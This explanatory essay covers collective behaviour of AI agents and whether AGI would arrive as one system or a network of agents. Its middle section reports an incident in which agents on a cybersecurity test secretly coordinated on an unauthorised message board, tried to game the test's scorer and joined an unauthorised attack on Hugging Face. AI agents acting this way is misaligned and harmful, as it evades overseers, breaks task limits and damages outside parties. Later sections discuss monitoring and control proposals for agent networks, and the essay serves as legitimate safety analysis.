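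*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. It found that the agents' activity showed many of the statistical regularities of human online communities, along with some patterns specific to the agents.

These regularities can't show whether the agents influenced one another. Language models learn from human writing, including forum posts, so an agent might reproduce human patterns even if it ignored every reply. If thousands of agents discuss a new product on the same day, they may be copying one another or all reacting to the same news.

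*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) distinguishes what agents write from the network of who replies to whom. Frequent replies show only that agents answer one another. An agent is influenced only if it later writes differently because of what it has read. Researchers could test for influence by hiding replies from randomly chosen agents and comparing their later posts with those of the other agents.

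People may also be responsible for some of what looks like social life among the agents. The paper on socialization states that no human users take part, but agents can be linked to human operators, and *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* mentions continuing debate about human presence on the site. The population's size and volume of posts are no reason to treat it as a single agent.

### Organisation on an unauthorised message board

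Agents with a shared problem organised themselves much further in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, intending each to work alone. About 1,200 found an improvised message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how the agents worked together. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research to examine the messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

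The board began with a request for help from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted. Many were stuck on similar tasks, so they shared an interest in getting the test's automated scorer to pass them anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Tasks from this group made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board.

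After about ten hours, the agent that had started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget for working on it. The newcomer became a coordinator, though nobody had appointed it. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and recipients often passed on parts of the work. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator.

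Certain experiments could ruin an agent's chances on its own task, so some agents became recruiters, looking for agents with little budget left and urging them to volunteer. One volunteer later tried to delay by two hours. Another agent replied that the volunteer had no score left to lose and that the result could save "hundreds". The volunteer then appears to have decided to keep its promise.

The agents also developed rules for sharing work. They wrote "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to block a plan, and an "owner" looked after a shared file or project. When one owner stopped responding and its file disappeared, a teammate looked for a precedent, announced a countdown and uploaded a backup when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent asked the board for consent to email an outsider and dropped the idea after a veto.

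These rules often failed. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead. Others overwrote shared work or ignored requests to pause. OpenAI says the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, for much of the reading, and cautions that the model may have made the agents look more coordinated than they were.

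### A collective goal or many copies of one model?

According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's technical report calls the incident the first known case of an "automated agent collective" acting offensively without authorisation. Treating the board as one agent does predict some of what happened. A group that wants to satisfy the scorer, and believes the scorer checks how each agent found its answer, would keep searching after finding the correct answer, as many of the agents did. The belief was false, and OpenAI says the extra effort did not improve their scores.

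The agents clearly influenced one another as well. On 11 July, after one of them reported a breakthrough, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%, which would have been very unlikely if they were isolated copies.

But the members had much the same goal as the group. METR used AI tools to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several, and METR did not check the classifications in detail. The most relevant ones were:

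| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

Nearly all of them seem to have hoped that the attack would reveal something useful for their own tasks. An observer who considered what one agent would do if it were stuck and heard of a promising lead could therefore predict that they would join. Neither this reasoning nor knowing the group's goal would predict which lead appeared or when.

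Shared origin is a strong alternative explanation, since about 95% of the agents ran the same internal OpenAI model. Copies with the same training that face the same obstacle tend to pursue the same goal without having agreed on it. They may also understand each other unusually well, which METR suggests as one reason the agents could make sense of cryptic messages with hardly any context. Two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart.

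Training may also have made the agents ready to cooperate. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from training in which agents were allowed to work together. The model had also trained while an earlier unauthorised message board existed, according to OpenAI's technical report. Because they share this training, the agents are more like the cells of a snowflake yeast cluster, which descend from one cell, than like strangers.

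The volunteers' behaviour is harder to explain if each agent cared only about its own score. Many believed they had already spoiled their chances, so they had little to give up. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." Agents with more to lose could be more careful. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment removed its own version minutes before submitting its answer, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

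Still, METR found many agents giving away discoveries with no clear benefit to their own tasks, and noticed no agents leaving the useful work to others. Each agent's habit of helping peers, carried over from training, could explain this. The group description is more useful for predicting that a job will get done when the agent responsible for it disappears, as with the missing file. To predict this, an observer needs to know what the team is trying to maintain, but not which teammate will step in.

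A larger test of this kind came early on 12 July, when many agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that METR's AI tools had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. Activity fell sharply, though another agent was coordinating work by the next day. This doesn't show how well the group could replace its coordinators, because so many other members stopped too that the group left to lead was much smaller.

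The agents that never found the board would make a better comparison. They had the same test and many presumably ran the same model, but METR's analysis covers only agents that used the board. If the agents working alone also looked for information about the scorer, the goal probably came from their training and their tasks. If they mostly gave up or kept to the assigned problem, exchanging messages must have helped give the other agents that goal, as well as helping them pursue it.

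## Would artificial general intelligence arrive as one system or as a combination?

Definitions of AGI usually describe what a system can do, not how many parts it has, so either a single model or a network of limited agents could qualify. Several researchers expect a network to reach AGI before a single model does. The two milder forecasts are based on economics and engineering, and the boldest is based on evolution.

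### AI services

Companies already offer AI services that each perform a limited task, such as translation, speech recognition or web search. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects developers to keep adding services until the collection covers every task that people can do. Some services would coordinate others, but none would have to be general.

The collection would also need a way to handle new tasks. Drexler reasons that AI will gradually automate human tasks, including those that make up AI research. Some services would then develop new services. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), a set of slides, Drexler writes, "Automated service development is general intelligence." If a hospital wanted to predict which patients will miss appointments, for example, development services would interpret the request, ask about anything unclear, build and test a predictor,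 and monitor it in use.

A translation service would not need to contain the machinery for building AI systems. Drexler also argues that a system of services is not equivalent to one agent maximising a utility function. He therefore predicts that the services will be capable collectively without having a collective goal, and the individual services need not be agents either. If he is right, AGI will be a combination, but this would be little evidence about whether agents form larger agents.

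*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019) doubts that such a system would stay so passive. Once a chief executive could improve neither the advice one AI gave nor the way another carried it out, the firm would have no reason to keep the executive. The services could then merge into one system with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Combining services for unfamiliar tasks also requires a broad understanding of the world, so the coordinating service might become the general agent that Drexler considers unnecessary.

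### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that AGI could well appear first as a patchwork of agents with complementary skills, and that this could happen without anyone planning it.

The argument that artificial general intelligence could arrive as a combination of agents starts from the unevenness of AI skills. A model may reason at doctoral level about a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Agents also have different tools, instructions and surrounding software, which often improve one kind of work at the expense of others. In one example, a search agent, a document reader and an agent that can run code together produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone.

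This argument depends on the agents having different weaknesses. Suppose each of five agents fails at 20% of the kinds of work that people do. If their failures are independent, all five fail at only 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, of the kinds of work. If the agents are copies of one model with the same tools, all five fail at the same 20%. The network must also send each job to an agent that can do it.

Cost is another reason to expect a patchwork. The best models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough, which creates a market for specialists. The price difference may shrink in absolute terms. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that if recent trends hold, the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $64 now would cost $1 in three years. Tomašev and colleagues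 reply that a specialist might still be slightly cheaper. But cost mainly determines which systems people use every day, and the patchwork hypothesis is about where general ability appears first. Businesses could use cheap specialists for most work even if general ability first appeared in a single system.

Shared protocols make a network of agents easier to build. The Model Context Protocol gives models a standard way to connect to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol gives agents a standard way to communicate with each other. If 100 agents all support the same protocol, they can work together without the 4,950 separate connections, one for each pair, that they might otherwise need. Tomašev and colleagues think these standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves. If agents stay difficult to connect, the network will remain sparse and general ability will take longer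 to emerge, but if connecting them becomes almost effortless, the network could grow faster than its safeguards.

### The argument from evolution

Evans and colleagues expect the next leap in intelligence to come from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents. The popular picture is of a single mind that improves itself until it has godlike intelligence, and they call its most basic assumption "almost certainly wrong". In their forecast, an agent with a hard problem would copy itself, give each copy part of the problem and merge the results. A copy that got stuck could do the same.

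Their confidence depends on AI following the path of earlier evolutionary transitions. Those transitions are a weak precedent for a society of diverse minds, because most large organisms evolved from near-identical cells that stayed together. The essay's main evidence that AI is already taking this path is the conversational style of reasoning models, but a single model writes both sides of those conversations.

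Evans and colleagues also point out that language models learn from what human society has produced, and infer that more powerful AI will come from richer social systems. The same fact could be a reason to expect a single system. Someone who had read every book in a library would owe most of their knowledge to others but still be one person. If training can put much of what a society has learned into one model, that model may not need a society of its own to become general.

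### Is a collection of specialists intelligent?

Even if a patchwork could do every task, some researchers would not call it intelligent. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell hold that intelligence means doing "more with less", as physicists do when they apply the inverse square law to gravity, electric charge and sound. A large collection of specialised calculators does more only by adding parts.

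Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that this standard would exclude most human thinking. In one classic experiment, people read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups along several roads at once. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without damaging the healthy tissue around it. The same idea works for the tumour, because weak rays from several directions can meet there. Yet only three of 15 people found this solution when the story was part of a memory task and nobody told them it was relevant.

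Experts are also less flexible than they seem. In studies that Kilov cites, radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture, and expert accountants had more trouble than novices applying a tax law that replaced an old one. Kilov concludes that human expertise consists largely of separate skills, and argues that AGI could similarly be an "archipelago of experts", made up of millions of specialised modules with only weak links between them.

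The comparison leaves out how people acquire their skills. An accountant who struggles with a new law can study it, and can also learn to cook or drive. A fixed collection of modules, however large, can do none of this. Kilov's archipelago would resemble human intelligence more closely if it could produce new modules when needed, as Drexler's development services are supposed to do.

### The case for a single system

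Ngo is not convinced that most difficult work can be divided among services. While writing his comments on Drexler, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he revised it as he wrote. It is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. Kosoy's objection to factored cognition is similar, because in both cases the parts of the work depend on understanding the whole.

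Ngo adds that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. A lawyer and an engineer both need to follow an argument, remember what a client wants and notice when a plan has failed. If every AI service needed these abilities too, putting them in one system would be more efficient. If that system could also learn new tasks quickly, it would not need retraining for each one and would be much like the AGI that Drexler hoped to avoid.

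Each of Drexler's services has a task that people know and can describe. Ngo's remaining technical argument is that AI systems often work better when training determines their internal structure, because people don't know what the best structure is. He accepts that AGI may have modules, just as a brain has lobes, but he doubts that they would be competitive if people had specified their roles and connections, or could even understand them.

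Developments since 2019 support much of this case. Drexler used translation as his main example of a bounded service, but a single language model now translates, summarises documents and writes code. General training now produces many skills that once required separate systems. Specialised systems still exist, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level. But a general model can use such a system as a tool, as a biologist uses a microscope, and the tool need not be an agent.

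Copies of a single model can also share what they learn in a way that different systems cannot. Genewein and colleagues point out that developers can copy an AI system together with everything in its memory. Developers can also combine what the copies learn afterwards. Suppose three copies practise on different problems, and their experience suggests changing the weight of one connection by +0.3, +0.1 and −0.1. The developer can average these changes and raise the weight by 0.1 in all three. Two models with different structures have no matching connection to adjust, so they have to train on each other's data or exchange messages, which can lose information.

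Liao and colleagues object that a generalist performs worse than specialists. In a very simple version of their argument, a model has one adjustable setting. Translation works best when the setting is 2, coding works best when it is 4, and the error is the squared distance from the best value. Two specialists can each use the best setting for their task and have no error, while a generalist has to compromise at 3 and has an error of 1 on each task.

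However, a real model has billions of settings and can usually recognise which task it faces, so it can develop separate responses for translation and coding without compromising between them. The proof assumes that no single configuration is best for all the tasks, which defenders of large general models dispute. Liao and colleagues also stress that no model leads on every benchmark, but AGI only has to do what people routinely do, not be the best at everything.

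Ngo also points out that the only general intelligence we know of is a species of individuals who pursue open-ended goals, so he thinks it makes sense to expect AGI to be similar. Both sides can cite this example, because people depend heavily on one another. It shows that an individual agent can have very broad abilities and that groups of such agents can achieve even more.

### Why bodies have cells and computers may not need them

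Cells are a central example for the network view, but bodies may consist of cells for reasons unrelated to intelligence. A cell takes in food and gets rid of waste through its surface. If its radius doubles, its surface becomes four times as large and its volume eight times as large, so each part of the interior has half as much surface to supply it. An animal as large as a whale therefore could not be a single cell, even if a single cell would be more intelligent.

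Computers don't share this limit. The trained model at the top of a computer system may be the lowest-level part that behaves like an agent, and that model can run on thousands of chips. On this view, biology gives no good reason to expect that AGI will consist of smaller agents.

Genewein and colleagues note that in large computers, moving data between chips can take longer than the calculations. This physical limit gives engineers a reason to divide up the work, but not to give each part its own goals. Bennett (2024) points out in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* that a graphics chip removed from a computer sits idle, whereas a living cell can pursue goals independently.

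Michael Timothy Bennett also gives the best reply to the objection. He measures intelligence by how efficiently a system adapts, meaning how little data and energy it needs to learn something new. If one drone directs a whole swarm and crashes, the rest have no instructions. If every drone can make decisions, the swarm can keep working after losing any one of them. In a body, cells, organs and the whole animal can all adapt, while an AI system usually adapts only in the top layer of software.

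Bennett supports this with a mathematical model in which a policy is better if it fits past experience and rules out as few future behaviours as possible. He proves that the flexibility of a system's lower levels limits how flexible its higher levels can be. For example, a manager with a flexible plan can't adapt if the staff may only follow a fixed rulebook. Cells could therefore make bodies more adaptable as well as solving the problem of size.

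This answers the claim that physical limits are the only reason for having cells, but it doesn't show that AGI needs something similar. Bennett calls his results purely theoretical, and they concern efficiency. A wealthy company may be able to make up for inefficient learning with more data and electricity. If it can, its engineers could build AGI from parts that don't adapt, though a more lifelike design might later prove cheaper.

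### Longer tasks and many copies

One premise of the patchwork hypothesis, that agents cannot complete long tasks, has quickly become dated. As evidence for it, Tomašev and colleagues cited time horizons of less than three hours for most models on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

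The two figures are consistent because one describes most models and the other describes one of the strongest. The hypothesis is about where general ability will appear first, so the strongest model matters more than the typical one. Its long horizon makes it less likely that long projects require a network. But the model's skills may still be uneven, since a system could write software for days and fail at other work that people find easy.

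Laboratories run large numbers of agents at once, as OpenAI did in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Most of these agents are copies of a few general models. Developers may call one copy a researcher and another a critic, but Genewein and colleagues say that such specialisation is often superficial and that gains in today's groups often result from "parallelization, not specialization".

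Translating a long book shows the difference. If one translator needs 100 days, 100 equally good translators could each take a chapter and finish in about a day, but each could have translated the whole book alone. A patchwork would be more like a pair in which one person translates from Japanese to French and the other from French to English. Neither could produce an English version alone, however much time they had.

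Most groups of copies resemble the 100 translators, so the present situation fits the patchwork hypothesis poorly. The copies got their general skills from the training of a single model, not from one another. Drexler's forecast fits better in one respect, because developers train a system centrally and then offer it for many limited tasks. But he expected complex services to be combinations of more specialised ones. He also defines a service by what it does, not how it works, so a single model could count as a thousand services. With a definition this broad, his forecast can hardly be wrong, but it no longer distinguishes a combination from a single system.

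Evans and colleagues correctly describe agents that copy themselves and divide up work, but the monolithic view better explains why the copies are capable. The evidence from late 2026 therefore suggests that general ability comes mainly from integrated models, and that combining them greatly increases how much they can do in a given time.

Combining agents could become more important once AGI exists. Genewein and colleagues list groups of AGI agents among four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, which they define as outperforming large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Even if no single agent were cleverer than a person, millions of them working much faster than people might reach that level. Genewein and colleagues leave open how far copies of one model can achieve more together than the sum of their separate efforts.

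### Testing groups and setting rules

A laboratory can test a new model before releasing it, but a patchwork of agents from many companies might form only after the agents are released, so nobody could test it in advance. Tomašev and colleagues propose that one sign of its arrival would be a network that routinely solves tasks no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general intelligence.

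To use this sign, testers would have to measure the members as well as the network. Suppose a network solves 90 of 100 varied tasks and its best member solves 60. The difference is evidence of a patchwork only if the best member had as much computing time as the network. Testers would also have to check that the extra 30 tasks come from many fields, because if all 30 were programming tasks, the network would be better at programming but not much more general.

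Even with such tests, there may be no clear moment when AGI arrives. The network might gain one skill at a time, or a better orchestrator might suddenly connect skills that were already there. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend following trends, including whether groups of agents form stable clusters that exchange a lot of information. Heavy traffic alone is weak evidence, as Moltbook shows. People may be part of the network too. If the network set its own objectives and hired people only for narrow jobs, Tomašev and colleagues would still call it a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense.

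Copies of a general model need a different test. One copy might fail to break into a protected computer system in a week, while 10,000 copies that share their findings might succeed in an afternoon. Evaluators could give the same task to one copy, 100 copies and 10,000 copies to see how the risk grows with their number.

Tomašev and colleagues also want rules for how agents interact. They propose controlled markets in which people monitor everything that enters or leaves. Each agent would have an identity linked to a legal owner. Before taking on a risky task, it would have to pay a deposit, which it would lose if an independent overseer found that it had acted negligently or maliciously. The market would slow automatically if activity rose dangerously fast. An agent that filled a shared database with repetitive material would pay a higher fee, because this would make the database slower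 and less reliable for others.

These rules have drawbacks. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careless competitors could undercut it unless customers pay more for certified agents. A market completely isolated from the world has little economic use, but every connection to the outside could let something harmful escape. If people have to approve each important action, a large network could produce more requests than they can read.

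Evans and colleagues similarly want institutions in which AI systems check one another. A courtroom works because judge, lawyer and jury have defined roles, whoever fills them. But if copies of one model fill all three roles, they may share blind spots. Tomašev and colleagues' plan depends on layers of defence that mostly fail in different ways. A person or a different model would therefore be a safer overseer than another copy of the model being overseen.

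### Would a halt still make sense?

Yudkowsky wants humanity to stop work on AGI and make people more intelligent first. Evans and colleagues warn that thinking in terms of a single mind leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist". Tomašev and colleagues expect networks to bring serious risks too, which weakens this warning as an objection to a halt. Ngo thinks a superintelligent system of services would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe than a unified agent, but he expects people to eventually build unified agents that overtake the services. If he is right, a combination would only delay the danger Yudkowsky has in mind.

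A halt to AGI development would be harder to enforce if general ability could also come from connecting existing models. Governments could try to limit the training of very large models, which requires big data centres, but they would also have to restrict orchestration software and the number of agents anyone may run. Such rules would be difficult to write without banning ordinary business software. Still, if general ability comes mainly from training a few large models, as it seems to at present, stopping that training would close the main route to AGI.

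A different objection to the plan to augment people is that networks of researchers matter more than individual brains. This is a good reason to improve how researchers work together, but it doesn't rule out augmenting individuals as well. Cumulative culture seems to have required people who were good at copying one another, and more intelligent researchers might also be better at choosing whom to trust and what to share.

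As an alternative to a halt, Drexler argues that AI-based security services could safely constrain later AGI agents, even superintelligent ones, which would give developers a reason to continue work on bounded systems. But Yudkowsky does not expect experiments on weak, safe systems to be enough. They disagree about whether people can learn to control a powerful system before building one, and they would still disagree if both expected that system to be a network.
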